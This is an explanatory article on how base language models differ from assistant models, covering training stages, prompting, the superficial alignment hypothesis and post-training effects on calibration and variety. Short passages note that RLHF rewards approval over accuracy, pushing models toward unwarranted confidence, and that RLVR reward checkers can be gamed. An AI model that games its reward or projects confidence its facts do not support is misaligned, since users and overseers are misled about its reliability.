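# Base models and assistant models

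## What base models and assistant models are

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. An assistant model is the same neural network after further training to answer users and follow instructions. The first phase, called pre-training, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes how the model responds. ChatGPT and its competitors run on assistant models, so most people have never used a base model and may mistake its response to a plain question for a malfunction.

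The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes an April 2026 test in which a group at the university ran four prompts through the base and assistant versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model that the French company Mistral had released the previous December. One prompt read "List three causes of World War I." The base model produced the text that surrounds an answer on a homework forum, but no causes: a line recording that a user called "greta r" had asked the question in November 2013, a count of the answers (one), an invitation to add another, and the name of the user who had answered. The assistant version answered the prompts in structured replies with headings, bold type and numbered lists.

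Pre-training explains the forum page, because on the web a sentence like that one often opens a homework thread and is followed by usernames and dates. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has fifty times as many parameters, behaves the same way. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now teaches AI to a general audience, typed "Why is the sky blue?" into it for his lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025). The model produced three more questions, about clouds, hurricanes and seasons, and then an advertisement for an exhibition on the weather.

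### Predicting the next token

Both kinds of model run on the same loop. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 of them. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

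P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to real text. Karpathy illustrates this with text from a forum page that reads "Viewing Single", where the next word was "Post". Suppose the network gives "Post" a probability of 3%. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is then −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. A small change to the parameters raises the probability to 4%, slightly lowers the probabilities of the wrong candidates, and reduces the loss to about 3.2. Meta repeated this process over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

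Because the draw is random, a base model can respond to the same question in quite different ways. Karpathy asked the Llama base model "What is 2+2?" three times. The first continuation gave the answer, 4, and then turned into an essay on objective truth. The second contained questions about whether it was 4 or 22 and why people group numbers as they do. The third repeated the question and followed it with a blog's notice that this was a featured post with no comments yet. The answer may well appear, but only as one of many plausible continuations of those words on a web page.

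### The stages of post-training

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a training recipe that had been stable at the leading laboratories since about 2022: pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2025 the laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The stages differ in their data and in the signal the training program uses to adjust the network.

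Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with good responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, contractors wrote both the prompts and the ideal replies, under written instructions to be helpful, truthful and harmless. By early 2025, according to Karpathy's lecture, language models drafted most such data, people edited some of it, and collections had grown to millions of conversations. In an earlier lecture, machine-transcribed in Fafadalilian's *Andrej_Karpathy_voice*, Karpathy described fine-tuning as next-word prediction with the dataset swapped. Like pre-training, SFT raises the probability of the token that actually came next, but it uses tokens from good answers.

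Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs no ideal answer. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score each response in line with the human rankings. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring ones less probable. Karpathy's *State of GPT* (2023) gives an example with three responses whose normalised scores are 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2. Training makes the tokens of the first more probable, those of the second slightly more probable, and those of the third less probable. Karpathy suggests that RLHF improves on SFT because people find it much easier to spot a good haiku than to write one. The weakness of RLHF is that the reward model predicts approval, not accuracy. The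 University of New Mexico group points out that if raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, RLHF pushes the model towards confidence whether or not the facts support it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers to problems such as mathematics questions and coding puzzles. The problems come without worked solutions, so the model generates its own long attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct result. Karpathy writes that models trained this way develop habits that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back over a failed step. Contractors could not easily have written examples of these habits, because nobody knew which kind of working would suit the model.

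The stages also differ greatly in size. SFT and RLHF are short. In his lecture, Karpathy compares a hypothetical three hours of SFT with three months of pre-training. RLVR can run far longer before the reward stops being useful, and in 2025 it used computing power that laboratories had originally intended for pre-training. Karpathy calls its reward functions "non-gameable", which seems too generous, since a program checks only what its author thought to check. Still, the growth of RLVR matters for any claim about what post-training can add, because people who described post-training in 2023 as a small final adjustment to a nearly complete model were describing SFT and RLHF.

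### Chat templates

A chat template converts a conversation, with its speakers and turns, into the single sequence of tokens that the network accepts. Each developer has its own format. In the one Karpathy shows for GPT-4, each turn consists of a special marker, the word "user" or "assistant", a second marker, the message, and a third marker. A short exchange about 2+2 takes 49 tokens in this format. The markers are new tokens that never occurred in pre-training, so the network learns to use them entirely from post-training.

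When someone sends a message in ChatGPT, the server wraps it in these markers and adds the opening of an assistant's turn. The model continues from there, token by token, until it produces the marker that closes the turn. An assistant model is therefore still a next-token predictor, but post-training has changed the probabilities so that an answer is by far the most likely text to follow that opening. A base model can also answer if the prompt is laid out as a dialogue, though it will often go on to write the human's next question.

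The template complicates the comparison at the start of this section. The New Mexico group gave the base model only the words of each prompt and gave the assistant the same words inside its template. This is the normal way to use each model, but the inputs were not quite the same, so part of the contrast in such demonstrations comes from the template.

### Karpathy's account of the difference

Researchers knew the distinction before 2023, but it reached a much wider public through "State of GPT", Karpathy's talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May of that year. On a slide headed "Base models are NOT 'Assistants'", Karpathy wrote that a base model "does not answer questions", "only wants to complete internet documents", and often responds to a question with more questions. "Wants" is shorthand here for the training objective. He added that prompt engineering can "trick" such a model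 into performing a task, and an earlier slide, on GPT-2, gives the method: "Make your model look like a document!" If the prompt reads like the first half of a document whose second half would contain the answer, the model does the task by completing the document.

The talk did not present post-training as pure gain. Volkov (2023), in live notes on *State of GPT*, recorded Karpathy's remark that RLHF models are not strictly improvements on base models. The slides put the loss in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

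H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has 99% of the probability, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits, and nearly every sample is the same. According to the slides for Karpathy's talk *State of GPT*, RLHF models "might confidently output very few variations", so base models can do better on tasks that call for diverse outputs. According to a listener's notes on the talk (Wu, 2023), Karpathy's example was a prompt that introduced a list of 100 made-up Pokémon names and gave the first seven. The base model continued the list with more names. Karpathy called this a toy example, and it shows where the effect might appear but doesn't measure its size.

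In later talks, Karpathy kept the same basic picture but changed the emphasis. In the lecture that Fafadalilian transcribed, he calls base models "internet document generators" and contrasts the large amount of pre-training text with the smaller, better collection of conversations used afterwards. In the 2025 lecture, he describes a base model as a simulator of internet documents, and an assistant as something close to a simulation of the skilled contractor who would have written the ideal reply. This description of an assistant fits SFT well but RLVR poorly, because in RLVR the model finds methods that no contractor demonstrated. By the end of 2025, Karpathy was describing models as the product of simultaneous pressures to imitate human text, collect rewards in mathematics puzzles, and win users' votes.

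### Base models that have seen instructions

Developers no longer separate training on raw text from later training on instructions as cleanly as the definitions above assume. Many now end pre-training with a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict tokens but on smaller, selected data that often include worked problems or conversations. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names mid-training as the main focus of language-model development in 2024, after SFT in 2023 and before RLVR in 2025.

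In October 2025 Karpathy published nanochat, a small but complete version of the ChatGPT pipeline that anyone can train for about $100. Willison's *nanochat* lists its default data. Mid-training used 568,000 examples, 460,000 of them from a conversation dataset and the rest multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. The SFT stage that followed used 21,400. A checkpoint saved just before SFT would count as a base model on a strict reading of the order of stages, even though it would already have trained on more than 25 times as many instructional examples as SFT uses.

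In January 2026, Arcee AI released two base models from a single training run. Both have about 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before annealing (the gradual reduction of the size of each training step towards the end of a run). Trinity-Large-Base was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens, including mid-training and annealing. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* explains the name "TrueBase": "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." If so, comparing an ordinary "base" release with its assistant version understates the effect of instruction data, because the base model has already been trained on some.

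TrueBase is a capable model. Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* reports that the model solved 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when the prompt contained eight solved examples. Comparing it with Trinity-Large-Base won't isolate the effect of instructions, because Trinity-Large-Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens and went through annealing.

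TrueBase also isn't a model of unaltered human writing. Arcee's data partner generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the run, mostly by rephrasing existing text. The two later phases together hold only 7 trillion tokens, so at least a trillion synthetic tokens went into the phase that produced TrueBase, unless Arcee left some unused. Ordinary web text also contains many questions followed by answers, as the homework forum shows, so "no instruction data" means only that nobody deliberately added any.

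### Who publishes base models

Outsiders can study a base model only if its developer releases it, and Karpathy observed in 2025 that few companies do. OpenAI published the parameters of GPT-2, a base model, in 2019 and offered the base version of GPT-3 through its API. Volkov noted that by May 2023 it offered no such access to GPT-4's base version.

Publicly available base models have come from developers of open-weight models, who let others download the parameters. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in both base and assistant versions in July 2024, and Mistral and Arcee have done the same with the models described above. Developers may also build several generations of assistant on one base model. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told the newsletter Interconnects that the company had compared itself with the base model of GLM 4.5, a Chinese system, because versions 4.6 and 4.7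 came from further post-training on top of it.

A published base model can still be hard to use. The website where Karpathy ran the Llama base model had withdrawn it by October 2025. Chat interfaces also tend to suppress the loops and stray forum pages that are typical of a base model's output, so the New Mexico group ran Ministral without one, on a single consumer graphics card.

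## Turning a base model into an assistant with prompts or a little training

Prompting a base model means writing the opening of a document in which the answer comes next. In Karpathy's example from "State of GPT", the line "Here's a poem about bread and cheese" works better than an instruction to write the poem, because a poem usually follows a line like that.

### One request, three prompts

A base model given only the request "Provide a synonym for 'bright'" may well continue with the next exercise, since the line could come from a vocabulary worksheet.

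A few-shot prompt presents a request as a pattern to continue. The user writes "happy: glad", "large: big" and "angry: furious" on separate lines, then "bright:" on a fourth. The most likely continuation is a synonym for "bright". The model will probably continue with a fifth pair, so the program running it should cut the output at the first line break.

A prompt can be written as a dialogue for the base model to continue. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) began the prompt with a short paragraph introducing a transcript in which an intelligent bot always gives a human useful replies. A request for a synonym for "bright" followed under the label "User", and the prompt ended with the label "Bot" and a colon. GPT-2 failed at all four sizes. The smallest model produced empty turns, the next stated that bright is a synonym for bright, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters,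 produced rows of question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer model with fewer than half as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, replied that brightness is a synonym for illumination, which is the right kind of reply but answers a slightly different question. It then wrote the user's next question. When Thomas added a second request, for an antonym of "complicated", Qwen3-0.6B-Base gave "simple".

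Thomas suspects that the difference comes from the amount of training data, which was perhaps 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Qwen3's documentation mentions no instruction training, but its pre-training data may still have contained instructions, which Arcee AI says is true of most base releases. Years earlier, Thomas had mistaken OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for a base model after it handled the same prompt well, but OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions.

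Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a longer dialogue prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It contained 14 fictional conversations between a human and a helpful assistant, 4,600 words in all, followed by the real request. The response ended when the model generated "Human:", the label that opens the other speaker's turn, so the model didn't write both sides of the conversation. None of the fictional conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests but left those of large models, up to 52 billion parameters, about the same.

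*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes such a prompt as conditioning in the probabilistic sense. The prompt makes helpful responses the most probable continuations without changing the model's parameters. The model must already have the abilities those responses require. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, for example, it must have learned multi-digit multiplication in pre-training. Askell and colleagues point out that a model imitating a capable assistant may produce text that falsely implies it can book a flight.

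### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a prompt can produce a rough assistant, a model may have little left to learn in post-training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

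"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a model, LIMA, that researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model of the same size that the researchers had trained on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

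These were striking results for so little training, but people still preferred GPT-4's response in 57% of comparisons. The test also measured preference, mostly on open-ended requests, so it gives little evidence of how well the model solves hard problems with one right answer.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used only a prompt, with no training. The 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, contains a general description of a helpful, honest assistant and three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT: a friendly opening, a list where suitable, and a closing summary. OpenAI's models graded the responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for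 its chat version. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47 but above the 2.90 it averaged with a bare template without examples.

The same study compared the two kinds of model token by token. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote a response, and at each position the researchers gave the base model the question and the chat model's text so far. The base model ranked the chat model's next token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Where the two models differed, the chat model's token was often stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or "sorry". This is good evidence that the models share most of their knowledge, but weaker evidence that the base model could have written the response, because at every step it was continuing text the chat model had written.

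URIAL did less well in a later test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared prompted base models with their developers' tuned versions on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B did about as well as their tuned versions, and both had been in the original URIAL study. On the second turn, the prompted models did significantly worse, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Lin and colleagues had warned that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might require training.

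### Where a change of style is not enough

Mathematics is where the hypothesis ran into most trouble. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

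The constant b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but it was still rising at a few hundred examples.

They also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. Preference judgments, which supplied most of the early evidence, can therefore be badly wrong about mathematics.

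Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models do not acquire their capabilities entirely in pre-training. They also mention another explanation that fits their data, which is that the extra examples may have taught the model to make better use of reasoning abilities it already had. A thousand examples is still very few, and a model that reaches 46.5% with them must have gained much of its ability in pre-training.

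In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from reasoning inside the network. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything before that step in base Llama-2 models and learned a correction ΔW, so that the predictions from the new scores, (W + ΔW)h, matched those of Llama-2-chat as closely as possible. The correction can favour some words over others, but it can't change how earlier layers combine the information in the question.

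The correction eliminated toxic and unsafe responses in the tests. On GSM8K, the 7B model's score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, while the chat version scored 23.0%. Across the 7B and 13B models, the correction recovered an average of 58% of the chat versions' improvement over the base models.

One problem is to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and gave $203. The chat model calculated $204, $160 and $330, for a total of $694. The corrected base model found the same three amounts but added them to get $894. Its answer was wrong by only one digit, so a high rate of token agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer in mathematics.

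### Measuring adaptation in bits

By this point, people were using "knowledge", "capabilities" and "superficial" in different senses. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, replaced them with a quantity. A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, their probabilities, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The task's complexity, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ with access to the model:

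C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program, P_θ is the same program with access to the model, and len(P) is the length of P in bits. The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect scores.

A program that solves school mathematics problems on its own would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation, but one that can use a pre-trained model might need only a prompt and a few lines of code. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis states that a pre-trained model makes short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "short", so they plotted the best score they could reach at each program length.

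Each program consists of a Python script and whatever data it needs. The model and standard software libraries don't count towards the length. This puts three ways of adapting a model on one scale:

- **Prompts.** The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. Predictable text is therefore cheap. The script adds 3,704 bits.
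- **Data subsets.** The program stores compressed training examples. It decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next. The examples count towards the length, as does a script of 2,832 bits, but the computing time doesn't.
- **Adapters.** These are small sets of extra parameters attached to the network's layers. The program stores their trained values, usually at 16 bits each, and no longer needs the examples that produced them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the smallest standard adapter has 8,192 parameters and costs 131,072 bits. The script adds 8,376.

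The main experiments used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, saved at the end of their first training stage, before mid-training. With an empty prompt, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts. If this one was, its script took up 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only 654. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary image file, raised the score to 78.4%, and longer programs did not do substantially better.

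This largely reconciles the earlier results. A few hundred bytes can bring out most of the model's eventual performance on GSM8K, but the remaining gains can still take much more information, which is what Raghavendra and colleagues observed as they added examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer Chen's objection. They found that training only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to call a change superficial only if one linear layer can make it. That seems right about the amount of information, but Chen's experiment still shows that some of the change has to happen deeper in the network.

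Post-training sharply reduced the number of bits needed for strong performance. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, 67.6%, and 25 million to reach its best on IFEval, 68.5%. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple rules, such as using only lowercase letters. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had minimal effect. Post-training also raised the best scores these methods could reach. For example, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

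All the lengths are upper bounds. No procedure can compute task complexity in general, so shorter programs may exist, and the base model's true ceiling may be higher than 58.4%. The researchers also couldn't estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so they can't say how much information about a task the model supplies.

The comparison before and after post-training is also flawed because developers included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in the post-training of SmolLM3 and Olmo3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added translation and a sentence-inference task to check for this, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval. The post-trained models had also gone through mid-training, which may account for part of the reduction.

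### When a base model gives a wrong answer

High scores from short prompts show that a base model can do a task, but low scores are much harder to interpret. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one. Pre-training rewards plausible text, and good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose. A model that has just read a multiple-choice question might continue "C. The answer is incorrect because...". Standard test software would take the "C", mark it wrong and ignore the rest. Better pre-training data doesn't solve this problem, because deliberate mistakes help make textbooks useful. Chan and colleagues found examples in a published training corpus, including a passage on a common error in applying supply and demand.

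They also tested 13 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. One prompt read "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. In a matching prompt, the second sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Across 7,600 prompts of each form, most models usually completed the first form with the valid conclusion and the second with the invalid one, that Ann had lunch. A model would give both answers if it simply picked the name that had appeared only once and copied the words that followed it.

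The experiment shows that a model can reach a correct conclusion through a shortcut, so a good test needs cases where the shortcut fails. It doesn't show that the models couldn't distinguish the two forms, since the word "Therefore" is usually followed by a conclusion and rarely by a statement that there isn't one. Chan and colleagues didn't test any assistant models on these prompts, so the results also don't show that post-training would help.

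Few-shot prompts and light training reduce the ambiguity. After eight questions with correct answers, a deliberate mistake in the ninth answer is unlikely. Fine-tuning on correct solutions has the same effect. Chan and colleagues accept that methods for getting a base model to follow instructions can control for the problem, but they consider few-shot prompts imperfect because the model may copy only the format of the examples or how often each answer occurs.

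That is a serious worry for multiple-choice tests, where a model can score points by guessing. It matters less for GSM8K, because copying the format of a worked solution won't produce the right number, and 72.2% would be very hard to reach without doing the calculations. There is also evidence that few-shot scores reflect something that persists after tuning. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models built on Llama-2 and Mistral. The base models scored close to chance without examples, but when the prompt included examples, their performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of the tuned versions. The correlation doesn't make the two scores interchangeable, and these were fairly small models, but it would be surprising if few-shot scores reflected only formatting.

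Prompting can establish a minimum for what a base model can do, but not a maximum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a weak result from a prompted GPT-4 base model, but the model may have been capable of more. Before treating a low score as a lack of ability, a tester would have to try better examples, repeated sampling and a small amount of training.

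## The same model before and after post-training

To find out what post-training changes, researchers take two checkpoints (saved copies) of one model, one from before post-training and one from after. They give both the same test and attribute the difference in results to post-training. The method works for anything a test can measure, including things that post-training makes worse.

### What can distort the comparison

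The most serious problem is a prompt that suits one version better than the other. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can post-train base models on their own. Its base models averaged 7.5% without examples in the prompt and 18.1% with a few. On GSM8K, the examples raised their accuracy from 20.4% to 45.0%. Instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1% across the benchmark, so post-training appears to add either 43.6 or 33.0 points, depending on whether the base models' prompts included examples.

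The bias can also favor base models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples. The gap reached 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The tuned models caught up only when the prompt included solved examples. A few examples can't teach a model that much arithmetic, so the gap probably reflects the prompts more than any loss of mathematical ability.

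One remedy is to give each version the kind of prompt that works best for it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) did this for nearly 30 pairs of models. The prompts for base models included a few examples, only to show the answer format, while the prompts for instruction-tuned models included none. This is probably fairer than using one prompt for both, but the two versions then differ in prompt as well as training.

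### What post-training adds

METR measured a large gain from post-training in a 2024 study of AI agents. An agent program runs a language model in a loop in which the model writes a command, the program executes it, and the model receives the result before writing the next one. METR assembled 195 tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering difficult science questions. It ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple agent program, which offered only Bash and Python. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

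The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. This 25-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. METR then added better tools and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. Success rose only to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

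The base model's prompt included a demonstration of how an agent should behave, but METR spent only a day or two improving it. METR thought better results were likely and would narrow the gap. It had also chosen some groups of tasks after checking that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could do at least some of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between versions.

More recent base models do much better as agents. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The success rate rose with post-training from 34.2% to 49.4% in one pair and from 37.7% to 74.0% in the other. The base models ran in a program called ASAP and the post-trained models in another, SWE-agent, so the study presents these differences as descriptive, not as a controlled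 estimate of the effect of post-training. In the recorded attempts, the Qwen base model often edited the code and tested its changes, but it was weaker at recovering from errors and finishing the job. Post-training made this partly developed way of working much more reliable.

An agent test can also miss ability that a base model has. According to *Before They Can Solve* (2026), many base models can't reliably write a tool call in the required format, so they fail before the difficult part of the task begins. The study replayed successful attempts by post-trained agents to find the decisive step, the first change after which the software passed its tests. Three measures based on this method ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions' scores did. This suggests that much of the variation between finished agents exists before post-training, but it doesn't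 show that the base models could have reached the decisive step unaided.

Post-training can raise or lower a model's score on a fixed benchmark. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven models before and after post-training on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, never by more than three percentage points.

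A model's average score can stay stable even when the model loses some correct answers and gains others. Harmon and colleagues counted both the losses and the gains, after subtracting an estimate of the changes that guessing would cause. They found that instruction tuning brought substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate losses elsewhere, with "moderate" meaning roughly 10% to 20% of questions. The losses were worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. They caution that a model may still have the knowledge behind a lost answer but not produce it under the new prompt.

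### Loss of calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 70% confidence, and 42 of them are correct, which is exactly 70%. It gives the other 40 with 90% confidence, but only 24 are correct, which is 60%. The model is well calibrated on the first group and overconfident on the second. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

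ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A model with a low ECE can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that guesses among four options and assigns each a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that pre-trained models are typically well calibrated, and that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was the first to describe poor calibration after RLHF. Hu and colleagues found the same change in all seven of their models. The ECE of Gemma-3-27B on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. If overconfidence accounts for all of the calibration error, the post-trained model's average confidence was about 96%.

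Xiao and colleagues trace the overconfidence to preference training. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would split its probability 70 to 30 between the two, but preference training tends to push nearly all of it onto the more popular response. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

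Preference training isn't the only cause of miscalibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on trivia questions at successive training stages of Olmo2-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. Confidence was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The ECE rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and then to 0.212 after RLVR.

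Tan and colleagues then gave the final model's answers to the base model and measured confidence by the base model's probabilities. The answers, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same, but the ECE fell to 0.027. They also trained a linear map from the final model's last internal state to the base model's. Applying this map to the final model's state gave an ECE of 0.031, so post-training had evidently not erased the information needed for good calibration. Results were weaker on harder questions. On the Natural Questions dataset, the base model's probabilities reduced the ECE only from 0.440 to 0.230.

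The base model isn't always the best source of confidence estimates, either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models and their base versions on five datasets. The base models' probabilities did poorly throughout compared with self-consistency, which measures how often a model's sampled answers agree.

The effect also depends on the training method. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems using SFT, reinforcement learning, or on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the own attempts of the model being trained, token by token. They measured how well a model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, with 0.5 being chance. The original model scored 0.594. Distillation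 raised this to 0.644, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320, meaning the model tended to be more confident about problems it went on to fail.

Confidence measured over the whole solution gave almost the opposite result. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the majority answer, first from all of them and then from the most confident tenth. Using only the most confident tenth raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the other two models' accuracy by about five points each. These experiments began with an assistant model, so they don't measure the change from base to assistant. They also test mainly whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a badly calibrated model's confidence may still do that well. But they do show that not every kind of post-training damages confidence in the same way.

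### Loss of randomness and variety

Karpathy's remark that RLHF models produce few variations now has experimental support. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe: one after SFT, one after DPO, and the finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

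West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. The post-trained models produced 7 far more often than any other number, and Llama-Instruct produced it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but only slightly. Their χ² scores, which would be zero if every number occurred equally often, were roughly a tenth of the post-trained models' scores or lower.

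When the prompt asked for ten numbers in a row, the result was less clear. All three 70B Tulu models used the numbers more evenly than the 70B base model, partly by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. The most common number of repeats was zero in the post-trained models, and three in both the base models and a real random-number generator. A random process would produce ten different numbers only about once in 650 attempts.

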